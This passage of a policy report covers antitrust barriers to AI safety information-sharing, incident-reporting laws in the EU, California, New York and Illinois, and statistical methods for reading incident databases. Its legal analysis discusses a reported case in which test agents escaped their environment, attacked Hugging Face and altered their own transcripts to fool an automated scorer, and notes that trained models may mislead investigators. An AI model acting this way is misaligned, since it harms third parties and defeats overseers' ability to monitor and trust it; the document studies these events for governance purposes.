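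Uncertainty about antitrust law can be enough to stop people from sharing. Just Security reports, in an article by people who helped develop a proposal for new legislation, that employees at leading developers often mention their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not collaborating more. A researcher who finds a serious flaw may have to wait for legal advice before calling a counterpart at another company. The American Action Forum's *Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and did not open an inquiry into new ones until February 2026.

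The law allows some sharing, since the Frontier Model Forum and Lantern both operate under it. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But officials have offered little reassurance. In April 2026 the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he wanted to make sure that AI companies weren't "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

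The antitrust agencies could publish guidance, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014, when they stated that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of threat information. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. The department restarted these letters in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). They often take months, although ProMarket notes that the department issued some quickly to medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. The wait would matter less for a permanent hub, which could have its rules reviewed once and then use them daily.

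Neither guidance nor a letter protects companies from private lawsuits. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit is not about warnings of misuse, but it may make company lawyers more cautious about sharing them.

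Only legislation could remove that risk. Congress passed a law in 2015 that exempted sharing for cybersecurity purposes, and in July 2026 members of both parties introduced a similar bill for AI. The bill covers six types of risk, including distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with biological or cyber weapons, and loss of the ability to oversee AI. A company that relied on it in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and solely to address one of those six risks, which do not include ordinary consumer fraud.

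The same bill would also protect agreements to delay a model's development or release, provided the companies notify the Justice Department first, which is much more controversial. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about coordinated slowdowns, and most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that in October the administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. A bill that protected only the sharing of warning signs would avoid most of these objections and still cover nearly everything in the table of shareable information.

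### Privacy, rivalry and free-riding

Privacy law matters most when companies share account identifiers. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, a company needs a legal basis for passing on personal data and may share only what its purpose requires. Lantern similarly lets companies share a signal only if it is necessary and proportionate and if the law and their published privacy policies allow it. Lantern also limits how long signals may be kept. Vulnerabilities and aggregate counts raise fewer privacy problems because they need not identify anyone.

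Even if the law let companies share everything, rivals would have reasons to hold back. A list of suspicious accounts is partly a list of customers, and a jailbreak reveals a weakness in a product. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Lawfare suggests that fear of regulators may explain this, but commercial secrecy would explain it equally well. The Forum limits how members can use shared information in order to reassure them, but a company would find it hard to prove that a rival had used a warning to improve a product rather than to make it safer.

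Companies can also benefit from a pool without contributing to it. The sender pays staff to check a signal, and the recipients get most of the benefit. Only 15 of Lantern's 31 companies shared any signals in 2025, up from 8 the year before. In the example of the five providers, if two stopped contributing, the other three could keep false alarms at about 0.3% with an alert level of 23. But their chance of detecting the campaign in a day would drop from 59% to 36%.

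A hub could make contributions a condition of membership. Lantern expects companies to contribute regularly, but it also counts feedback on other companies' signals and reports of results as contributions. By that standard, 23 of the 31 companies took part. This flexibility helps because small companies may have few signals to offer. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, found that offenders may move to smaller platforms because those have fewer resources to stop them. If a hub expelled small companies for contributing too little, offenders could still move to their platforms.

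The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will also share less if sharing a warning could trigger a legal duty to report an incident to the authorities.

### When one mistake spreads to every provider

Sharing could most harm the people whom a company flags by mistake. Suppose five providers each wrongly close the accounts of 100 people, with no overlap. Without sharing, each of these 500 people loses one service and can still use the other four. If every provider automatically copied the others' decisions, all 500 people would lose access to all five services.

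Lantern does not allow automatic enforcement. Someone at the sending company must check a signal before sharing it, and each recipient must investigate for itself and act only if it finds a breach of its own rules. If each of the four recipients in the example caught 90% of the mistakes independently, the chance of all four missing the same one would be 1 in 10,000, so almost certainly none of the 500 people would lose every service. But if all four relied on the same classifier or trusted the sender's description, they might all miss the same 10%, and 50 people would lose every service.

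Repeated signals can also create false confidence. If one company flags a person and a second flags them because of the first company's signal, a third may think it has two independent warnings. Each signal should therefore include a record of where it came from.

The harm from a mistaken signal depends on which company receives it. Someone who loses a bank account may be unable to pay rent, while losing access to a chatbot is usually an inconvenience. After Lantern admitted financial institutions, BSR reviewed the additional risks and recommended, among other things, that companies assess appeals carefully. Lantern sends signals about suspects who are themselves children only to the company directly involved.

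Correcting a signal across companies is harder than sharing it. Companies removed 44,210 signals from Lantern in 2025, but that total includes routine deletions, so it isn't a count of mistakes. Only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it. Someone who wins an appeal at one provider may still be flagged at the others and not know which company raised the flag. An AI hub's rules could require any company that upholds an appeal to notify the company that uploaded the signal, and require the hub to pass the correction to everyone who received the signal.

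## Setting rules for reporting incidents

A company that belongs to a sharing hub still chooses which warnings to pass on. Incident-reporting laws remove part of that choice by requiring companies to tell a public authority when something goes wrong. The European Union and California have such laws, and New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test.

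### The rules and their dates

The EU's AI Act places two reporting duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or models and put them on the market. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets fixed deadlines for these reports for companies that choose to sign it, as OpenAI did.

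California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a reportable incident in essentially the same way as SB 53 but set a shorter deadline for reporting it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes a common reporting framework that governments and companies may adopt.

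| Rule | Who reports | Reportable events | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | 2 August 2026, though related rules start later |
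| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same harms; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Under the Code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | Duty from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
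| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers | As in California | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers | As in California | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
| OECD framework | Nobody has to | Any injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | None | Published in 2025 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed most rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028 but did not postpone Article 73. The postponed rules include the ones that define which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whom Article 73's reporting duty binds in the meantime. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, interprets the duty as already covering AI in some products that have their own safety laws.

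### What counts as an incident

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an incident, which differ mainly in how much harm they require. The OECD counts any injury or disruption of critical infrastructure that an AI system led to, even indirectly. Under the AI Act, the injury must be serious, and the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. If an AI system caused a power cut that engineers fixed in an hour, the OECD's definition would cover it, but a European company could argue that it didn't have to report it.

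California's four kinds of critical safety incident are:

- theft of a model's parameters, or tampering with them, that leads to death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, under conditions that narrow the category a good deal.

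Under SB 53, only the deception category can apply before anyone gets hurt. Legislators chose this when they amended the bill. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists an amendment that limited some categories to events that actually cause harm.

None of these laws covers near misses in general. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses to look for hazards, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

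### Who reports, and to whom

All the laws put the main duty to report on developers or providers, who may not be the first to know about an incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on other industries to propose combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. California's emergency services office, which receives reports under SB 53, must also accept them from the public. In the EU, anyone can complain to a national authority that a company has broken the AI Act, but that process is ill-suited to someone who knows only that they were harmed.

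Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider normally reports to the authority in the country where the incident happened. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows a new exception for systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company. Reports about these systems usually go to the AI Office, which then informs the national authority.

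Without a rule, even an obvious recipient of an incident report can be hard to find. Fischer and Presta report that when OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

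### How fast, and with what evidence

A company rarely understands an incident within two days. The AI Act therefore lets it send an incomplete report first and a full one later. Under the Code, the company then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident. Anthropic did not notice its January intrusion until August, so even a one-hour deadline would not have led to an earlier report. A strict deadline also gives a company a small reason not to search old logs, since any search may turn up something it must report.

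The rules on evidence vary more than the deadlines. Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before altering its system in ways that could affect a later study of the causes. Signatories to the Code keep their incident records for at least five years. The AI Office can order a company to retain data about systems the Office supervises. California's law does not specify which logs a developer must keep, and it requires little in the incident report beyond a date and a short summary.

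An order to keep evidence cannot recover records that are already gone, like the missing agent logs from July. Preventing such losses would take a minimum retention period for the logs of all agent runs, including uneventful ones. The AI Act will require providers to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but this rule has been postponed and would not cover most internal tests.

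### Publication, penalties and protection

Incident reports stay largely confidential. The AI Act obliges authorities to protect trade secrets and security. The AI Office must publish its decisions against companies, but it doesn't have to publish the incident reports it receives. California will publish an anonymised summary of its reports each year from 2027. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) worry more about governments keeping information from each other. Some state laws restrict officials from passing on what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, even though the federal government is better placed to act on a national security threat. The EU can share such information with other countries under a confidentiality agreement.

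The maximum penalty for failing to report an incident is much higher in the EU than in California. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, puts the EU maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a hypothetical company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. California's maximum is $1 million, which the legislature cut from $10 million before passing the law.

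Employees have some protection when they report problems. EU whistleblower rules cover people who report breaches of the AI Act, and SB 53 makes large developers provide an anonymous internal channel, according to the law firm O'Melveny. But California's amendments removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. That may prove to be a mistake, because many of the summer's incidents involved an outside testing company.

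Companies that report serious incidents get limited legal protection. The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission says reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The company may still face a fine or a lawsuit over the incident.

### The July intrusion under California law

On 10 August an official from California's emergency services office told a legislative hearing that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had already checked the attack against each clause of the definition. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply.

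That category covers only incidents in which a model uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The incident must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's wording is narrower, and ExploitGym was meant to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met.

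They were less sure about deception, but they wrote in July, before the August investigation found that agents had altered some of their own transcripts. That finding strengthens the case for deception. But the investigation also found that the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, and a lawyer could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. The California official spoke sixteen days before either report came out.

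The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet and probably decides the result. The actual harm was small, but this was an autonomous cyberattack, and the catastrophic risks that companies must assess under SB 53 include serious cyberattacks that AI carries out autonomously, according to Fortune (2026). Arnold and Llerena object to the condition itself because a company often can't know whether an incident shows increased risk until somebody has investigated, and the report is supposed to start the investigation.

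The developer also makes the first judgement on all this in private. The chair of the committee that held the hearing said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. New York and Illinois have adopted essentially the same definition, so a similar intrusion in January would raise the same doubts there.

### The July intrusion under EU law

Article 73 of the EU AI Act does not apply, because agents taking an internal hacking test are not a high-risk system on the market. The relevant duty is in Article 55. OpenAI notified the AI Office, but whether it had to is disputed. Fischer and Presta say the attack arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, because it caused none of the listed harms. The Commission's guidelines add cybersecurity breaches to the list, but they are not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026)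 concludes that this intrusion was reportable but that future ones may not be.

The Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which expressly include cyberattacks, fits the attack most easily. A company that had not signed the Code could rely on the Act's narrower list, and perhaps also on Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing of a model before it reaches the market. That exemption might cover the unreleased research model, so GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part in the attack could matter a good deal legally.

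The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes as the first test of how the rules are enforced. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also under investigation and that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

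A rule on near misses might have mattered more than either of these. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, an alert led OpenAI's responders to the agents' message board. If OpenAI had been required to report this within 72 hours, a regulator would have known by 30 June. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the intrusion began. But both dates assume that the staff recognised a near miss, and on 27 June they advised that the test could continue.

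### Harm that several firms' agents cause together

In a hypothetical case, a hospital's AI purchasing agent sees that a wholesaler lists a drug as "available", so it waits a few days before ordering more. The wholesaler's agent uses that word for stock it expects to receive from the factory. The factory's agent has sent the batch to another buyer because the wholesaler's order was not marked urgent. The hospital runs out for two days and a patient becomes seriously ill. Each agent followed its instructions, and each runs on a different developer's model.

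It isn't clear that anyone has to report this. Article 73 probably doesn't apply because ordinary purchasing software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Even if it were, each provider would have to connect its own system to the patient's illness, and none has the other firms' records. The harm is serious enough to report under Article 55, but each developer has only the record of a routine order. SB 53 requires reports only of a catastrophe, a theft, a loss of control or deception, and none of these occurred.

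The OECD's definition would cover the case because it refers to harm from "one or more AI systems", while the AI Act refers to "an AI system". But the OECD framework does not require anyone to report incidents.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, found the same assumption in the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, that an incident involves one faulty system and one event. The high prices at German petrol stations don't fit that pattern, and neither does the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading systems reacted to one another and shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. They want the final guidance to cover harm that arises from interaction between systems or builds up over many events, and to give users, researchers and whistleblowers a confidential way to report it. The European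 Commission (2025) says in the draft that it seeks to align with the OECD wherever possible, so a natural first step would be to read "an AI system" as "one or more".

A better definition would still not settle who files the report. In the example, only the hospital knows that a patient was harmed, and it is a deployer, not a developer. If the hospital could report the shortage without saying who was at fault, an authority could ask the wholesaler and the factory for their parts of the log and reconstruct the sequence of events.

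### How aviation collects near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports. Its analysts read what comes in and sometimes phone the reporter for details. They remove the names, send the identifying part of the form back to the reporter, and warn the people who can fix the hazard. They also put anonymised reports in a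 public database.

In return, the FAA does not use pilots' reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still record it, but it waives the penalty when the pilot sent a report within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally, and had no violation in the previous five years. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. Operators must report accidents under separate rules, and the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent body, investigates them.

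The system works partly because so many pilots fly similar aircraft that removing a name from a report hides who wrote it. It also helps that pilots are on the plane, and so have a strong personal interest in getting hazards fixed.

AI companies differ on both points. Only a handful of them could have lost track of 1,200 agents during a test of an unreleased model, so removing OpenAI's name from such a report would do little to hide the company's identity. Confidential reporting may therefore suit individual engineers better than companies. An engineer can stay anonymous among hundreds of colleagues, as long as the report doesn't include details that only a few people knew.

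*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine incident reporting schemes in safety-critical industries. It treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as one of the main design decisions, and its working definition of an incident includes near misses. Under the aviation model, the AI Office or a state agency would receive the mandatory reports on AI, while a separate body with no power to issue fines would collect reports of near misses.

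### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, the research organisation GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief in which Zaheed Kara makes seven recommendations for US state and EU rules. The right-hand column of the table shows how each one applies to the summer's incidents.

| Recommendation | Gap in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Include near misses | The warning signs of May and June produced no mandatory report |
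| Include training, evaluation and internal use | The attack came from an internal test |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | METR and Redwood Research investigated by invitation, within limits that OpenAI set |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Hugging Face learned whose agents they were nine days after the intrusion began |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | About a tenth of the agents' logs were missing |
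| Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly | Google confirmed its cases only after a newspaper asked |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Four developers had incidents involving the same testing company |

Extending reporting rules to internal use would not be enough by itself. SB 53 can already cover incidents inside a company, and the intrusion fell outside the law because it did not meet its thresholds for harm and risk. The recommendation on near misses would do more. Whether rules cover internal use still matters elsewhere. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), for example, treats frontier AI as a security-critical sector, like aviation and nuclear power, but designs its mandatory regime for incidents after deployment.

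OpenAI itself now wants a stronger SB 53. According to Fortune, the company argued in August that the rules should go beyond reporting.

### Reports on open models and agents

GovAI's recommendations are about regulating frontier developers. In their memo for New York, Matias and Zhang are more worried about systems that no frontier developer runs. They cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used AI models that anyone can run locally to power a worm, a program that copies itself between devices. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread.

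If such a worm escaped, there might be no developer with logs of it. The RAISE Act covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them, so it might not apply to anyone involved. Matias and Zhang would look instead at how autonomously a system acts, where people deploy it, and which tools it can use.

They also doubt that companies will report well on themselves. They think the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and that there are no agreed standards for writing a report or analysing an incident afterwards. They want independent reporting, with infrastructure that makes it easy and strong rules on conflicts of interest. They also worry that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results, can give the model an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. If so, an investigator shouldn't rely on a model's own account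 of what it did.

A duty to report incidents is harder to apply to everyone who deploys an agent than to frontier developers, which are few and have lawyers and security teams. Deployers include shops and clinics that could not analyse a log in 72 hours, and possibly not at all. For them, a short form covering what happened, when, and with which product would probably produce more useful information than a strict duty.

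### Objections to wider reporting

The most practical worry about a broad definition is that it would overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. Anthropic searched its own transcripts and found 9.2 million with signs of internet access but only four intrusions. If the law had required a report for every such sign, Anthropic alone could have sent millions. Arnold and Llerena would reserve urgent reports for the most severe events and let companies report other things periodically, in anonymised totals. Under that plan, Anthropic would have sent four reports and a table of counts. They also want regulators to have the power to adjust the categories, because some events become less informative once people understand them.

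Duplicate reports add to the burden. From January, one serious incident could require reports to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, with at least three different deadlines. California may accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025), but Congress has not created one.

Companies also fear that a report will become evidence against them. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests a deposit that developers pay on joining and get back gradually if they participate in good faith. A narrow safe harbour could stop a regulator from fining a company over a promptly reported near miss, while still letting victims sue using evidence from elsewhere. Mandatory reporting also helps because, as Arnold and Llerena note, when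 reporting is voluntary, the companies that disclose most attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

Detailed reports could help attackers, particularly if they describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. This is a good reason to delay publication and leave technical details out of the first notice. It is a weaker reason not to report at all, because other companies may have the same flaw and can't fix it if they don't know about it. OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw in software that JFrog also supplies to other customers. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies directly.

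Aviation's safe harbour protects people who report honest mistakes that hurt nobody, but excludes accidents, crimes and repeat offenders. The exclusions matter because some critics will see a safe harbour as a way to escape penalties by filing a report. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could have gained protection for the message board by reporting it in June, but not for the attack on Hugging Face in July.

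## Judging from incident reports whether harm is rising

Reporting rules give an authority a pile of reports, and the pile can grow even if nothing has become more dangerous. Its size depends on three things:

Reports = use × harms per use × share of harms that somebody reports

Suppose reports double while use triples. If people report the same share of harms as before, total harm has doubled, but harm per use has fallen by a third. If people have instead become twice as likely to report a harm, total harm hasn't changed and harm per use has fallen by two-thirds.

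The overall rate of harm can fall without a product becoming safer, because the mix of users can change. Suppose a chatbot harms teenagers in 50 of every million conversations they have with it, and adults in 5. In the first year each group has a million conversations, so there are 55 harms, or 27.5 per million. In the second year adults have five million and teenagers still have one million. There are now 75 harms, but the overall rate has more than halved, to 12.5 per million, even though the rate within each group is the same.

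### Separating harm from exposure

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for comparing two periods. The analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. In the main example, US users seek support from an AI system about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the question is in how many of these conversations each year the system encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

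The analyst then estimates exposure (here, all such conversations) and harm (the ones that go wrong) separately. Direct measurements are the best evidence, followed by combinations of partial sources and then by experts' ranges. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to give an estimate. Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per use, and the two trends together determine the category:

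| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

The analyst also gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. A program draws random values from these ranges many times and counts how often each category comes up. When the direction of a trend differs between draws, the program moves weight to a fifth category, "unclassifiable".

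Mengesha and colleagues tried this on five questions:

| Question | Harm | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots' answers about self-harm, 2024 to 2025 | 2.4 million to 4 million conversations | 4 million to 12 million conversations | Mitigating (59% of the weight) |
| Self-driving car crashes, 2024 to 2025 | 537 to 1,021 | 57 million to 187 million miles | Mitigating (91%) |
| AI-enabled data breaches at large financial firms | Sources disagree | Attempted attacks unknown | Unclassifiable |
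| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors | A few documented cases | Police use estimated from data that end in 2020 | Unclassifiable |
| Deepfake investment scams | Probably rising | Attempted scams unknown | Unclassifiable |

The classification for cars is the stronger of the two. US law requires companies to report these crashes, and the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. Most of the crashes involved property damage, so the result is weak evidence about serious injuries.

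In the chatbot case, harm per conversation fell by about 44%, but 1.6 million more conversations went wrong than the year before, so "mitigating" is an unfortunate label. The estimated fall depends almost entirely on OpenAI's measurements of its own models. From the company's charts, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT gave undesirable answers 60% of the time until July 2025 and 8% by the end of the year. They applied these figures to every chatbot, including Google's Gemini, although Google had published no data on how often such conversations occur. OpenAI's test also used difficult conversations, so the totals may well be too high.

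Incident databases barely influenced either classification. For the chatbot question, a search of one database found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold rise. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Most of the unclassifiable cases lack a measure of exposure. Criminals don't report their failed attempts, and state and local police forces don't systematically publish how often they use facial recognition. For the financial firms, even the direction of harm was unclear, because recorded breaches fell from 117 to 50 at large firms but rose from 927 to 1,300 across the whole sector.

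### Harms that nobody reports

Before a harm can appear in a public database, someone has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and tell somebody who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If 70% of harms got through each of these six steps (an invented figure), the database would contain about 12% of them. If publicity taught more people to recognise AI's part in a harm, and the share passing that step rose to 90%, the count would rise by about 29% with no change in harm.

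Some harms are far more likely to be reported than others. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user can be in the news within hours. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has described the pattern.

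Fraud complaints can be roughly corrected for underreporting. Research that the US Federal Trade Commission cites suggests that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, so the true number of victims may be about 20 times the number of complaints. However, the underlying surveys date from 2005 to 2017, and victims of deepfakes may be more or less willing to complain. If the share of victims who complain stayed constant, complaints would still follow the trend in fraud, even if the estimated total were badly wrong.

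Another approach is to compare incidents with the volume of AI news. The OECD (2026) found that the number of reported incidents was rising but that their proportion of all AI-related news events was stable. This helps correct for growing media interest in AI, but news coverage is a poor measure of use. For example, a month of extra stories about AI companies' share prices would lower the proportion of incidents even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

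### Estimating the missing incidents

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Epidemiologists use the same method, capture–recapture, to estimate how many cases are missing from their records.

Suppose one database holds 120 incidents, another holds 90, and 30 appear in both. The first database contains 30 of the second's 90 incidents, so it seems to catch a third of all incidents. If its 120 incidents are a third of the total, the total is:

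120 × 90 ÷ 30 = 360

The two databases hold 180 different incidents between them, so the estimate implies that another 180 are missing from both. Even under ideal conditions, this estimate has a margin of error of roughly 90 either way from chance alone.

The method assumes that appearing in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. That assumption fails if both databases draw on the same news coverage. Suppose there are 360 incidents but only 150 reach the news. If the first database records 120 of those 150 and the second independently records 90, they will share about 72. The estimate is then 120 × 90 ÷ 72, or 150, which is the number of incidents that reached the news and leaves out the other 210.

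The estimate can also be too high. If the databases describe the same event so differently that an analyst recognises only 20 of the 30 matches, the estimate rises from 360 to 540. Databases that specialise in different countries would also inflate it, because they would share too few incidents.

A second source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as hospital records or complaints to consumer agencies, would be better. A third source would also let analysts check whether incidents in one source are unusually likely to appear in another.

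### The two main public databases

The best-known public databases are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, and both depend mainly on the news.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | News articles, court filings and posts that people submit | News events from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day |
| Selection | Human editors | Language models |
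| Coverage | Harms and near harms | Harms, and "hazards" that could plausibly lead to harm |
| Duplicates | Editors group reports of the same event | Later articles often become new entries |
| Latest count | Incident numbers up to 1828 in mid-November 2026 | About 19,533 incidents and hazards at the start of December 2026 |

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 17,629 entries in mid-September and gained about 1,900 in eleven weeks, which is more than the AI Incident Database has collected in its history. But many of the monitor's entries describe no harm. Mengesha and colleagues found earlier in 2026 that 37% were hazards. One recent hazard entry describes a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit.

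Duplicates also inflate the monitor's total. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the software adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. A lawsuit or court ruling months later can then appear as a new incident. Two entries dated 1 December 2026 appear to describe the same breach of Canadian government networks, and one combines it with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network.

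The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but its growth partly reflects how its editors spend their time. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) records 101 new incident numbers from August to October 2025, and the later roundup (Atherton, 2026) records 148 from May to July 2026. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, where reports of manipulated election videos led Atherton to search back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The 148 also include a wrongful arrest from 2021.

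Each entry also counts as one incident, however much harm it involves. Incident 1824 is a romance scam in Taiwan that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people, while Incident 1568 is a delivery robot hitting a bus shelter in Chicago. Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's open problems whether a failure that recurs, or that harms people across many deployments, should count as one incident or many.

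Counts for recent months are incomplete because reports arrive late. The AI Incident Database publishes the time between each incident and its first report, which analysts could use to estimate how many recent incidents have not yet been reported. Mengesha and colleagues' software instead leaves out the latest three months.

### Borrowing from drug safety

Drug regulators also receive reports without knowing how many people used a product safely. They look for combinations of drug and side effect that turn up more often than the rest of the reports would suggest. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

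Ratio = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link the product to the harm in question, b is the number that link it to other harms, and c and d are the same two counts for all other products.

Suppose an authority has 10,000 reports about AI agents. One shopping agent accounts for 200 of them, and 20 of those (10%) are about duplicate payments. Among the other 9,800 reports, 196 (2%) are about duplicate payments, so the ratio of the two percentages is 5. Analysts often look for a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a statistical test showing that chance is an unlikely explanation. By chance, about four of the shopping agent's reports would be about duplicate payments, so 20 easily meets all three criteria.

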